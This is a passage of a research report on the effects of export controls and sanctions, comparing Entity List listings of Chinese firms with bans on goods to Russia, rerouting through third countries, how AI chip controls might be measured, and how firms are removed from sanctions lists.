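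| Research | Firms studied | Data | Revenue | Assets or capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albertson and colleagues | Chinese firms on the Entity List | 2012–2024 | −58% | −36% |
| Ahn and Ludema | Firms sanctioned over Ukraine, including some outside Russia | 2012–2016 | About −25% | About −50% |
| Nigmatulina | Sanctioned firms in Russia and their subsidiaries | 2012–2020 | More than +20% | +38% |

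Nigmatulina gives two reasons why her results differ from Ahn and Ludema's. They included foreign companies owned by sanctioned Russians, some of which had to close, and their data ended in 2016, before most of the state support arrived. Both reasons are convincing, but they do not prove that her larger gains are right. Her figures are in roubles, so a firm that paid more for the same machine would appear to have gained capital. She replies that profits rose too, which higher input costs alone would not explain. Revenue at these firms may also have been rising before the sanctions, but she found a clear break in the trend for capital.

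She could also test for survivorship bias more directly than Albertson and colleagues could, because the Russian company register shows which firms are still active. Sanctioned firms were no more likely to disappear than other firms, and her results held when she used only firms active in all nine years.

Other research on the same period falls between these two results. According to the University of Florida's *Sanctions on Russia's businesses haven't worked* (2023), sanctioned firms suffered modest losses at first, then adapted by reorganising their subsidiaries, changing suppliers or getting government help.

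Chinese firms did worse than Russian ones, although China's government is richer and at least as willing to support favoured firms. The most likely explanation is the type of restriction. The 2014 sanctions largely cut Russian firms off from Western finance, and a state bank can replace a Western loan quite easily. The Entity List cuts firms off from goods and technology, and a subsidy can pay for a substitute only if someone makes one. In line with this, Ahn found that losses were much greater in industries that relied on Western services, including technology. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) followed restricted goods instead of named firms and found that Russian companies dependent on those imports lost output.

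The comparison is limited because nobody has applied the same method to both countries. If Chinese firms moved more of their business to unlisted affiliates than Russian firms did, some of the apparent difference is not real. Russian firms had less to gain from doing so because the Treasury's 50 percent rule already covered their majority-owned subsidiaries.

### Lost customers and replacement suppliers

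Whether a Chinese firm can replace an American supplier depends partly on other sellers. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, studied both buyers and sellers, using a database of which companies sell to which. They covered the Military End-User and Unverified Lists as well as the Entity List, so some of the restrictions were fairly mild.

One study estimated how each American supplier's shares would normally have moved with the market and compared that with how they actually moved after BIS listed one of the supplier's Chinese customers. The shares lost 2.5 percent more than expected in the 20 days after the announcement. This loss averaged $857 million per supplier and totaled about $130 billion across all 156.

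The $130 billion is a fall in market value, not an annual loss of sales. It reflects how much investors lowered their estimate of all future profits, including profits they expected to lose through later restrictions. If the average loss of $857 million was 2.5 percent of a supplier's market value, the average supplier was worth around $34 billion, so a few very large companies probably account for much of the total.

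The suppliers' accounts show that their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent compared with similar firms. Banks also lent to them on worse terms. Their spending on buildings and equipment did not fall significantly. In the three years after a listing, suppliers did not replace the Chinese customers they lost with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

Suppliers also stopped selling to some Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. They ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50 to 75 percent more often than before and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new relationships with Chinese companies. They may have feared that an unlisted customer would pass goods to a listed one, or that BIS would list it next. The database relies on public filings, websites and press releases, so a supplier that simply stopped mentioning its Chinese customers would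 appear to have dropped them. But the fall in revenue suggests that at least some of these relationships did end.

This caution makes a listing work a little like a countrywide control, even though no rule imposes one. It presumably makes it harder for front companies to buy, since nervous suppliers are most likely to refuse a new Chinese buyer with no history. It also hurts ordinary Chinese firms, and a government cannot adjust it, because each supplier decides for itself how cautious to be.

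If American suppliers also abandon unlisted Chinese firms, the comparison group suffers too, and Albertson and colleagues would understate the damage to listed firms. Ahn points to a bias in the other direction, which arises when customers leave a restricted firm for an unrestricted competitor. If sales worth 10 move from a listed firm to a comparison firm, the gap between them widens by 20, twice what the listed firm lost. Nobody knows which bias is larger in the Chinese data.

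Listed Chinese firms replaced their lost suppliers faster than American suppliers replaced their lost customers. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant change in a listed firm's total number of suppliers, because new Chinese suppliers replaced American ones. Existing suppliers outside the United States also earned more revenue after a listing. The best-known example is ASML, the Dutch maker of the world's most advanced lithography machines. Listed Chinese firms bought more of its equipment for several years, until the Dutch government restricted the sales under American pressure.

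This finding and a 58 percent fall in revenue can both be true, because a count of suppliers does not measure what they supply. A chipmaker can replace an American toolmaker with a Chinese one and still produce fewer working chips. The two studies also covered different firms, and suppliers of ordinary parts are surely easier to replace than suppliers of specialised machines.

### Coercion and denial

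Whether these effects justify $130 billion in losses depends on what the government wanted from the listing. Most older research on sanctions asks whether the target changed its behaviour. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials, separated that aim from two others when it assessed United Nations sanctions on particular people, groups and goods. According to the Geneva Graduate Institute, its database covers 63 episodes between 1991 and 2014. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, give the success rates:

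| Purpose | UN success rate | What success might mean for a listed chip designer |
|---|---|---|
| Coerce a change in behaviour | 10% | The firm stops its military work |
| Constrain what the target can do | 27% | Its next military chip is late, worse or more expensive |
| Signal that a norm matters | 27% | Other firms see that military work has a price |

A sanction meant to coerce a firm or government works only if someone decides that giving in is better than holding out. That person may be ideologically committed, or may be able to shift the hardship onto the public, as Russia's government did. A constraint, or denial, does not depend on such a decision. If a company cannot get a machine and nobody else can make one, the control works whatever the company's managers decide.

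Time also affects coercion and denial differently. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that about 40 percent of successes at changing behaviour came in the first year, while at least 60 percent of failures lasted more than three years. A target that has not given in early has usually begun to adapt. When the aim is denial, several years of delay may be what the government wanted, so a listing that holds back a weapons programme for five years before losing its force may succeed even if the target never changes its behaviour.

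Most published reasons for Chinese listings concern military modernisation, so denial is the fairer test for them. The UN's 27 percent is only a loose guide to what BIS can expect. Many UN targets were armed groups or governments in small, poor countries, and the analysts judged success case by case. If all 63 episodes counted towards both rates, the difference between 10 and 27 percent would be about 11 cases. Djankov and Su (2025), in *The targeting of economic sanctions*, also found that UN sanctions tend to be well targeted, while unilateral American ones are often "off the mark".

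Governments adopted targeted sanctions partly because broad embargoes had caused political trouble. Drezner (2011) reviewed the research in *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* and concluded that targeted sanctions had solved many of the political problems, but that there was no systematic evidence of better results in the targeted country. A government may therefore prefer a list of names because it is easier to agree on, whether or not it restrains the target more.

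The Brown Daily Herald's *Watson panel evaluates U.N. sanctions* (2013) reported an early comparison from the UN research, in which commodity sanctions appeared highly effective while arms embargoes did little by themselves. This offers limited encouragement for chip controls, which resemble arms embargoes because they stop a target from buying something. Commodity sanctions typically cut a target's income by stopping it from selling something, such as diamonds.

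None of the firm-level research measures denial directly. Revenue is a reasonable proxy for a company that depends on sales, but a poor one for an AI developer. A developer with rich backers could lose half its sales and still train a dangerous model if it kept its chips. Another might grow quickly on state contracts while remaining short of computing power. To judge the effect of listing such a firm, a government would have to estimate how much computing power the firm obtained, including through related companies and chips rented abroad, and how much it would have had without the listing.

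## Measuring what happens to the flow of controlled goods

Research on controlled goods mostly uses customs records instead of company accounts. Economists use the customs records to estimate how much of a banned product still reaches the target country, then look at what happened to the factories that needed it. The best evidence comes from Russia, where researchers obtained customs records of individual shipments after Western governments banned the export of thousands of products to the country following its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

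### Banned imports into Russia

Egorov and colleagues compiled the bans of 35 countries by hand and matched them to about 6,000 customs codes. The bans covered 36 percent of Russia's pre-war imports by value. The researchers tracked each product by the country that shipped it, so German and Brazilian ball bearings counted as two flows. This was useful because governments had banned different goods. The EU's list, for example, was close to Britain's but overlapped very little with those of Australia, Canada and Taiwan.

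Egorov and colleagues compared each banned flow with flows of other products from the same country and of the same product from other countries. They did this because a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the bans with other effects of the war. Many Western companies were leaving Russia anyway, banks were refusing payments, and Russian arms factories wanted more parts.

Suppose Russia's imports of unbanned German goods fell by 40 percent, its imports of bearings from countries with no ban rose by 10 percent, and its imports of other goods from those countries did not change. Without a ban, imports of German bearings would have fallen from 100 to about 66 (100 × 0.6 × 1.1). If they actually fell to 30, the ban reduced them by 55 percent (from 66 to 30), although the total fall was 70 percent.

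The real average was also 55 percent. The effect grew from 32 percent in the second quarter of 2022 to 72 percent at the end of 2023. Banned and unbanned flows had moved together before the war, which makes the comparison more credible. Using the date of each ban instead of the start of the war gave an effect of 59 percent.

A perfectly enforced ban should produce a fall of 100 percent. Exemptions and smuggling explain part of the shortfall, but some of it comes from the way the researchers matched bans to customs codes. Switzerland, for instance, banned wristwatches only above a certain price. Egorov and colleagues had to count every watch under the same code as banned, so legal sales of cheaper watches make the Swiss ban look less effective than it was.

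### Rerouting and new suppliers

Egorov and colleagues excluded ten countries that stayed on fairly good terms with Russia, including China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, from this first comparison. If Turkey sold more bearings because Germany had stopped, using Turkey as a benchmark would have exaggerated the fall in German sales. They then measured the ten countries separately and found that Russia's imports of banned products from them rose by 138 percent on average and had at least tripled by the end of 2023.

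The 138 percent rise in imports from friendly countries offset only part of the 55 percent fall in imports from the banning countries because it started from a smaller base. For example, if Russia had bought 100 from the banning countries and 20 from friendly ones, the new amounts would be 45 and about 48, and the total would have dropped from 120 to 93. Egorov and colleagues estimated that total imports of banned products fell by 27 percent, so the friendly countries had made up for about half of the loss. When they based the estimate on the date each product was first banned, the fall was 18 percent.

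Russian customs records list both where a shipment came from and where the goods were made, so they show when a German bearing arrives from Istanbul, provided the importer tells the truth. Egorov and colleagues found that rerouted goods accounted for almost all of the increase in imports from friendly countries, and that about two-thirds of the increase consisted of goods made in countries that had imposed bans. The real share may be higher, since importers have good reason to hide a Western origin.

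Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, used coarser data that run a year longer and reached a different conclusion, that Russia had mostly switched suppliers and re-exports were limited. Direct EU exports of restricted goods to Russia fell by 73 percent, and by 93 percent for the 50 types of goods that matter most for weapons. Exports of restricted goods to Russia from countries on the Caspian Sea rose by 63 percent, and Turkey's exports of the 50 priority types roughly quadrupled. But countries that imported more of a product from the EU sold only slightly more of it to Russia, with each 1 percent increase in imports associated with a 0.02 or 0.03 percent increase in exports.

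Egorov and colleagues have better evidence on re-exports than Ito because they could see the declared origin of the goods. Ito had to infer origin from national totals, and a country like China buys so much from Europe that a large re-export trade with Russia would hardly change its imports. But Egorov and colleagues measured each flow's growth relative to its prewar level. Few Western goods were rerouted before the war, while Chinese factories already sold a great deal to Russia, so a small percentage rise in Chinese-made goods could be worth more than a huge percentage rise in rerouted ones. Their method also removes any general growth in China's exports to Russia. Lefebvre (2026), in *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention*, found that by 2023 China supplied more than 60 percent of Russia's imports of the products under EU bans. Rerouting and new suppliers were probably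 both important.

The distinction affects what a government can do. It can try to stop a German bearing in Istanbul by putting pressure on the German manufacturer or the Turkish trader. It has much less influence over a bearing that a Chinese company designs, makes and sells.

Some economists doubt that total imports fell at all. Brooks (2026), in *European Hypocrisy on Russia*, argues that the flow of German and Italian goods to Russia has not fallen if one counts shipments through Turkey, Central Asia and the Caucasus. This is hard to establish from trade totals, because Turkey and Kazakhstan also keep some of the extra goods they buy. Still, a full offset is possible. Yotov (2026), in *Perverse Trade Sanction Effects*, studied complete trade sanctions and found that trade with third countries usually rises in response, in extreme cases so much that the target trades more than before.

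### Firms that had used the banned goods

Lost imports do little damage if factories have large stocks or can buy a substitute at home. Egorov and colleagues checked this by linking the customs records to the accounts of more than 2 million Russian firms. They counted a firm as exposed if, between 2019 and the invasion, it had ever imported a product from a country that later banned its export to Russia. About 2.5 percent of firms, or more than 50,000, met this test.

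The exposed firms lost about 14 percent of their revenue compared with similar firms that had not imported such goods. The loss was about as large in 2023 as in 2022, so the firms had not recovered. It was larger in science and technology, at nearly 18 percent. A firm counted as exposed if it had made even one purchase in three years, so firms that depended heavily on banned goods presumably lost more than average.

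The damage also spread to other companies. Egorov and colleagues used railway records to see who supplied whom, and found that having an exposed supplier hurt a firm about half as much as being exposed itself, while having an exposed customer hurt it about a quarter as much. Revenue fell across whole industries in proportion to their exposure, so competitors did not make up the lost sales. The state did not make up the loss either, and the value of the government contracts that exposed firms won fell by 31 percent. By contrast, Nigmatulina, one of the same researchers, had found that firms sanctioned by name after 2014 gained contracts.

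Western governments had also sanctioned many Russian firms by name, which might have reduced their revenue regardless of what they had imported. The researchers accounted for this by estimating yearly changes in revenue separately for named and unnamed firms. If being named cost the average firm 20 percent of its revenue in 2022, the calculation would remove that loss before estimating the effect of the bans. In effect, it compares named firms that had imported banned goods with named firms that had not, and does the same for unnamed firms.

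This separates the two kinds of restriction well if being named harms firms with and without exposure equally, but the harm may be unequal. A named importer can lose foreign suppliers of legal goods, while a named firm that buys everything in Russia has none to lose. Some of the harm from being named would then be counted as harm from the bans. The error is probably small, because named firms must be a minority of the 50,000, but the 14 percent does not measure the effect of controls on goods alone.

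### Fifty war-critical goods

An average over thousands of products includes luxury watches as well as missile parts. Egorov and colleagues looked separately at components that Ukrainian military intelligence considers relevant to Russian weapons. They found no significant fall in imports of these components, and possibly a rise. Russia was still getting the parts, although wartime demand might have pushed imports even higher without the bans.

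Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), of the KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, reach a more positive conclusion in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, which follows the same 50 priority types of goods that Ito examined. They found that the value of Russia's total imports of these goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period. Direct shipments from the countries that imposed the controls had practically stopped, and China supplied about 75 percent of the remaining imports.

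The results differed a good deal within the list:

| Goods | Main suppliers before the invasion | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits for precision weapons | The Netherlands, at about $20 million a month in 2021 | Hong Kong became the largest supplier but hardly replaced the Dutch sales |
| Bearings, optical parts and similar components | China, France, Germany and the UK | Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand sold much more, and the total probably fell little |

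Russia seems to have prepared for the loss of the circuits. Its imports of them from the Netherlands jumped to $63 million in December 2021, two months before the invasion.

Risinger and colleagues warn that their figures miss some trade. Russia no longer publishes detailed customs data, and the unofficial records are incomplete after 2023, so the researchers added up what other countries report selling to Russia. The United Arab Emirates publishes no product-level figures. Kazakhstan's figures stop in February 2024, and Thailand's stop in February 2025, its highest month on record. China and Hong Kong appear to report less than Russian customs recorded. The figures therefore exaggerate the fall in trade since 2022, because trade has moved from countries that report well, such as Germany, to countries that report badly.

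If reported imports have dropped from 100 to 50, omissions could account for the whole fall only if unreported trade were as large as all the reported trade. The Emirates' share was about 5 percent in 2023, according to an earlier KSE investigation, so most of the missing goods would have to come from other countries. Imports therefore seem likely to have fallen substantially, though perhaps not by half.

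Lefebvre's results look worse for the controls. For nearly two-thirds of strategic products, purchases from countries without sanctions had more than replaced the lost imports by value. But this is a share of products, so total spending can still fall sharply if the rest include the most valuable items, such as advanced circuits.

Value is also a poor guide to quantity when prices change. Lefebvre compared the prices that Russia and other buyers paid for the same product from the same country. Russia's prices rose by more than 20 percent after the invasion, and by about 40 percent for the 50 priority goods. Ukraine, which was also at war, paid less than 5 percent more. Transport and insurance explain only about 3 percentage points of Russia's increase. The main reason seems to be that the remaining sellers faced less competition and charged more.

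| Spending on a product, compared with before | Quantity if the price is unchanged | Quantity if the price is 40% higher |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% |

Egorov and colleagues, however, found no extra rise in the price per kilogram of banned products. The two findings are compatible if Russia paid each supplier more but bought more from cheap suppliers. A Chinese part at an inflated price can still cost less than the German part it replaces. In that case the controls reduced the quality of Russia's imports, which their value and weight don't measure.

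### Warnings to banks and traders

The tracker also includes a case in which a threat against named parties apparently helped enforce a control on goods. In 2023 Russia bought $1 million to $10 million a month of one group of priority goods from India. The group includes electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras. Purchases rose to $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, when only China sold Russia more. In September they fell to $7 million.

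In July, the US Treasury reportedly warned Indian banks that they could face secondary sanctions for handling payments for sensitive goods. Secondary sanctions punish companies in third countries for dealing with the main target, and a presidential order of December 2023 had given the Treasury the power to impose them on foreign banks. Losing access to dollars would cost a bank far more than it could earn from a few shipments of cameras.

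The timing is not a perfect fit, because trade kept growing for at least a month after the reported letter. Banks may have needed time to react, and goods already on order may have gone through. Alternatively, Russia may have finished a large one-off purchase. Risinger and colleagues report similar warnings and changes of behaviour in Central Asia, which makes the threat the more likely explanation. If so, the US government did not have to find each trader or inspect each box, because the banks had an incentive to do the checking.

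How other companies reacted also depended on what they stood to lose. *To Comply or Not to Comply* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used shipping records from India, Pakistan, Vietnam and Mexico, none of which joined the sanctions. Local subsidiaries of Western companies cut their sales of banned products to Russia by 34 percent relative to other products. Domestic firms raised theirs by 36 percent, which more than made up for the subsidiaries' cuts.

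Domestic firms that sold a lot to Western customers were more likely to comply. Those that bought a lot from Western suppliers increased their sales of banned goods to Russia, even though US rules can cover products made with American technology. Li and colleagues suggest that such firms can protect their supplies by using a proxy to import Western parts. They estimate that 69 percent of the increase in domestic firms' sales was Western goods passing through. This implies that the threat of losing customers or bank accounts deters evasion better than the threat of losing supplies, at least while proxies are easy to find.

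The Western subsidiaries also sold more of the banned products to countries friendly with Russia, so some goods may still have reached Russia indirectly.

Threatening traders also works only if the list of banned goods is complete. *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, 2026) reports that gaps in the EU's early bans let Russia keep importing military goods in 2022 and 2023. When the EU closed the gaps, direct exports stopped but indirect ones continued. The bans raised the cost of trade by only 19 percent, whereas a ban that nobody could evade would make trade impossible at any price. Exports fell to 8 percent of their pre-war level after governments increased pressure on intermediary countries in early 2024.

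*European weapons still reach Russia. More than a third pass through Turkey* (De La Feld, 2026) reports, from the same research, that indirect exports ran at 13 to 24 percent of the pre-war average until January 2024 and then fell to 6 percent. By then the EU had both extended its ban to all 42 categories of military goods and stepped up enforcement, so it is difficult to say which change contributed more to the fall. Most of the trade passed through four places: Turkey (36 percent), China (23 percent), Hong Kong (16 percent) and the Emirates (10 percent).

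Enforcement is easier when transshipment is concentrated in a few hubs. In a simulation, Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues (2026) found that closing five hubs would cut Russia's imports by a further 10 percentage points. In practice, new hubs can open quickly, as India's sales in the summer of 2024 suggest. Political alignment helps predict where they will open. Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025), in *Dodging Trade Sanctions*, found that after the war began, Russia-friendly countries were 20 percentage points more likely than neutral ones to export military goods to Russia.

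The flow of controlled goods also depends on enforcement inside the sanctioning countries. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) found that the EU had largely stopped direct exports of the goods Russia's military needs most. But member states enforce the rules differently, so an exporter can ship from wherever the checks are weakest.

### Controls on China and customs codes

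Nobody has done an equally detailed study of US chip controls on China, partly because customs codes do not match the controls. Customs codes sort goods by type for duties and statistics. The international six-digit code for processors covers both AI chips and the chips in washing machines, and it does not record total processing performance. Researchers who map US controls to trade codes therefore have to count a whole code as controlled even if the rule covers only a few products in it.

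Trade statistics can make a completely effective chip control look like a failure. Suppose China imports $10 billion of chips a year under one trade code, and $1 billion of them are above the US threshold. A control that stopped every chip above the threshold would reduce recorded imports by only 10 percent. If the buyers spent that $1 billion on permitted chips like the H20 instead, recorded imports would not fall at all, even though China would receive much less computing power.

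Customs data alone can also overstate a control's success, because imports fall when a country learns to make a product itself. Liu and colleagues found that the US controls of 2007 led Chinese firms to spend more on research, and Egorov and colleagues note that those firms' suppliers also innovated more. If this research produces a good domestic substitute, imports may stay low for years after the control has stopped denying the target anything. The same problem will affect any study of the H200, which reached China after domestic chips had taken much of the market.

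Research on goods therefore needs to include domestic production, and preferably its quality. This makes little difference for Russian electronics in the short run, since Russia makes few advanced chips, but it could completely change the result for China.

### Comparing the two kinds of research

Listed Chinese firms lost 58 percent of their revenue by the published estimate, and Russia's imports of banned goods fell by 27 percent. Because one figure measures revenue and the other measures imports, they don't show that listing firms is twice as powerful as banning goods.

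| | Research on named firms | Research on controlled goods |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Listed firms with similar unlisted ones | Banned products with products nobody banned |
| Usual outcome | Revenue, assets and staff | Imports into the whole country |
| What it easily misses | Business that moves to a sister company | Smuggling, changes in quality, and who finally gets the goods |
| What a large fall can hide | A firm that still gets the technology it needs | A favoured buyer that still gets all it wants |

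Even the two revenue figures, 58 percent for listed Chinese firms and 14 percent for exposed Russian ones, are not comparable. Listing can cut a firm off from every American product, while an exposed Russian firm may have lost one input out of hundreds. The Russian figure also applies to more than 50,000 firms, compared with 149 in the Chinese sample, so the total economic damage could easily be greater in Russia.

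When the aim is to deny computing power, the value of imports is as poor a guide as revenue. The relevant quantity is how much computing power each developer can use:

Computing power available = sum over all chip types of (number of chips × performance of each)

A count of the chips available to a developer has to include those it buys legally, through smugglers or from domestic manufacturers, and those it rents abroad. The value of imports is a misleading measure because smugglers charge a markup, so a developer may spend more and receive less. Counting chips without considering their performance is little better, since an H20 has far less computing power than an H200.

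The calculation also has to distinguish new chips from those already installed. Suppose a developer with 100 units of computing power planned to add another 100 this year. A control that cuts its purchases by 27 percent leaves it with 173 units instead of 200, a reduction of 13.5 percent. If it keeps buying at the lower rate, it reaches 200 a little over four months late. The same 27 percent cut would do far more harm to a factory that uses up its imported parts every month. Results from Russian manufacturing therefore probably overstate how quickly a similar fall in chip imports would affect AI training.

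A direct comparison of the two kinds of control would need four groups of purchases in the same country and period:

| | Goods that anyone may buy | Controlled goods |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed firms | Baseline | Effect of controlling the good |
| Named firms | Effect of naming the firm | Effect of both together |

The Russian data come close to allowing a comparison of controls on firms with controls on goods. Egorov and colleagues know which firms governments had named and which products they had banned, and the customs records identify each buyer by its tax number. They only adjusted for whether a firm had been named, but a researcher could estimate the effects of naming firms and banning products, along with any extra effect of combining them. As in studies of listings, the researcher would have to include purchases by related companies and find unnamed firms that resemble the named ones.

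The period around October 2022 offers the best opportunity to separate the effects of the two kinds of control on Chinese AI developers. Before then, a listed developer faced restrictions on American technology while its unlisted rivals could buy Nvidia's best chips freely. Afterwards, the countrywide control covered them all. Comparing listed and unlisted developers before October 2022 would help researchers estimate the effect of a listing. Comparing the later slowdown among unlisted developers with what happened to developers in countries without controls would help them estimate the effect of the chip rule. Nvidia's sales records and BIS's licensing files could supply much of the data on legal purchases. Researchers would still have to estimate each developer's smuggled and rented computing power, and the existing smuggling estimates cover only China as a whole.

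## Removing firms from a list and lifting controls on goods

Entity List entries don't expire, so a firm stays listed until officials agree to remove it, even if its owners, products and customers have all changed. Most controls on goods don't expire either, but BIS can lift one for every buyer at once by publishing a new rule, without assessing any particular firm.

### Petitions to BIS

When BIS (2008) widened the grounds for listing firms, it also gave listed firms a formal procedure for requesting removal. A firm writes to the chair of the End-User Review Committee with its reasons, and the chair circulates the request to every member agency. The 30-day limit for a vote starts only then, so the whole process has no fixed length.

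The regulations do not specify what a firm must prove to be removed from the list. In practice, it has to persuade the agencies that the grounds for its listing were wrong or no longer apply, which is difficult if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published only one sentence to explain the listing of 110 firms. BIS must tell the firm its decision but need not explain it, and the firm cannot use BIS's ordinary appeals process.

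If the committee is not unanimous, an agency that favours removal can appeal to the higher committees, which do not require unanimity. The firm cannot, so it needs an agency to appeal for it. For a listed address, BIS accepts requests from the "owner or operator", so an innocent tenant in a Hong Kong office block may have to rely on the landlord to make one.

The Commerce Department expects about 20 removal requests a year for the Entity List and the Unverified List together, each taking about 15 hours to prepare, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Input on Entity List Removal Requests* (2026). The Entity List alone has 3,313 entries, so fewer than one in 160 would apply each year. Firms may not apply because they think a request is hopeless or don't want to answer the agencies' questions.

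The committee also has to review entries that nobody has challenged, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says the committee does this every year. It checks whether the grounds still apply and whether the names and addresses are correct. It may add affiliates, so a review can expand an entry as well as remove it.

### Petitions to the Treasury and the UN

The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, decides petitions for removal from the SDN list and its other lists. OFAC's *Quick-Reference Guide* gives two grounds for removal. A petitioner can use evidence that existed at the time of the listing to show that it had no proper basis. Alternatively, the petitioner can show that circumstances have since changed, for example because a listed company has dissolved or stopped the conduct that led to its listing. If OFAC listed the party for several reasons, the petition has to answer all of them.

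Global Sanctions' *US De-listing* describes how to petition OFAC for removal from its list. OFAC aims to check that a petition is complete within 10 business days and typically sends a first questionnaire within 90 days, but it has no deadline for a decision. The petitioner can ask for a redacted summary of the evidence behind the listing or behind an earlier refusal. If OFAC refuses the petition, the petitioner can go to court or apply again with "new arguments or evidence" (OFAC, *FAQ 1261*).

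OFAC expected about 300 petitioners a year when it proposed its online portal, according to PolicyRisk's *OFAC Wants Comments on a Portal for Sanctions Reconsideration* (2025). OFAC can use what they submit for enforcement, so a firm with something to hide has good reason not to apply. The portal opened in June 2026. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expects it to change how people file petitions but not how long decisions take.

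The Treasury removes names far more often than BIS does. ACSS (2021), an association of sanctions specialists, put the number at hundreds a year. Some of these removals are administrative. The 84 names in Global Sanctions' *US removes 84 people and entities from SDN list under ‘modernisation initiative’* (2026) included people who had died, and the Treasury has also cleared up 18 sets of duplicate entries. The number of removals is therefore a poor measure of how many listed parties reformed.

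An independent Ombudsperson reviews requests for removal from the United Nations list of people and groups linked to Islamic State and Al-Qaida. The Ombudsperson asks governments for evidence, interviews the petitioner and judges whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. Gathering information normally takes four months and the dialogue with the petitioner takes two, but the Ombudsperson can extend both.

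A committee of Security Council members decides whether to remove a name. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless every member agrees to keep it or one refers the case to the full Council. At BIS, by contrast, a firm stays listed if committee members disagree.

The UN process has the best statistics. The *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024) lists 102 completed cases, 71 ending in removal and 31 in refusal. In August 2018 the office had reported 57 removals in 74 cases (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2018). The success rate fell from 77 percent in those earlier cases to 50 percent in the next 28, perhaps because people with the strongest cases applied first.

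Petitions have become rare. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2025) had accepted 112 by March 2025, only one more than six months earlier. Individuals acting alone filed nearly all of them, so the success rate is a poor guide to how a listed company would fare in a similar process. The UN process also depends on a working Security Council. By August 2026 the Council had gone eight months without agreeing on who should lead its committees that year (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*).

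### Corrections and reforms

Removals from the Entity List are "rare and often due to clerical errors", according to Albertson and colleagues. MUFG's *Tightening the Noose on Export and Licensing Restrictions* (2024) shows one later removal among the 306 entities added in President Trump's first term, though this comes from a bank's chart, a fairly weak source. But the Commerce Department's *Removal of Certain Persons From the Entity List* (2017) removed seven parties in places such as Germany, India and Singapore, all at their own request.

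In November 2025, BIS removed Arrow China Electronics Trading from its list, mostly as a correction. A month earlier, it had listed businesses connected with Arrow, an American electronics distributor. BIS also removed six names that it had treated as aliases of Arrow's Hong Kong company, but kept that company on the list. BIS (2025) cited new information about how the businesses were related, along with promises of better compliance.

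Arrow's removal may not have been a diplomatic concession, although it took effect on the day BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule under the truce with China. BIS did not mention the truce in its reasons, and the main beneficiary was an American company. Arrow's lawyers at Arnold & Porter also worked on the removal, as the firm announced in *U.S. Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* (2025).

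Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network-monitoring equipment, is a clearer case of changed conduct. BIS listed it in February 2024 because the Egyptian government had used its products for censorship and against dissidents. By October Sandvine had left 32 countries and was leaving 24 more, and BIS removed it from the list.

A firm can also get off a sanctions list by changing its owners. In April 2018 the Treasury sanctioned the Russian aluminium producer Rusal and its parent En+ because the businessman Oleg Deripaska controlled them. It lifted the sanctions in January 2019, after Deripaska had cut his stake in En+ from about 70 percent to 45 percent and given up control of the board. The Treasury had to notify Congress first, according to the legal reference page *OFAC RPPR 31 CFR 501.807* (2024).

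The limits on Deripaska's control were at least as important as the share sale, which alone could have satisfied an ownership test like the one in the Affiliates Rule. The Treasury also had a reason to be flexible because its sanctions had disrupted the world aluminium market.

ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer, left the Entity List in March 2017, after admitting that it had illegally shipped American equipment to Iran. It had promised to discipline the staff responsible, but it paid them bonuses instead and misled BIS about having done so. In April 2018 BIS issued a denial order, a separate penalty from an Entity List entry, which banned the company from receiving any American goods. ZTE stopped most of its operations within weeks.

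BIS lifted the ban in July 2018, after ZTE had paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted a BIS-selected compliance team for ten years. These were serious changes, but President Trump's intervention also contributed to the reversal. He had announced that he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business.

### Removals as diplomacy

In January 2025 BIS removed three Indian nuclear and rare-earth organisations that it had listed in the late 1990s. BIS's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) justifies the removals by the benefits of energy cooperation with India and mentions no change at the three organisations. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, described removals as "incentives" for countries to work with the United States.

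In the truce of late 2025, the United States made a different kind of concession to China by ceasing to add names to the Entity List. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, calculated that BIS had added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. Pausing additions was easier to arrange than removing firms, because leaving a firm off the list does not require a vote.

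In April 2025, China put 11 American companies and institutions on its unreliable entity list, which barred them from trading with China or making new investments there. It put another 16 on an export control list, which stopped them from buying Chinese dual-use goods. China suspended both measures under the truce and renewed the suspensions for two months from 10 November 2026.

Trade is still restricted under the suspensions. Chinese companies have to apply before dealing with any of the 11 firms (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms*, 2026), and exporters need licences to send dual-use goods to the other 16 entities (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026).

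A government can also list firms so that it can offer to remove them in later negotiations. WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026) counts 76 additions to China's unreliable entity list in 2025, against three in 2024 and two in 2023. Most targets were defence companies that had sold arms to Taiwan, so bargaining was probably not the only motive.

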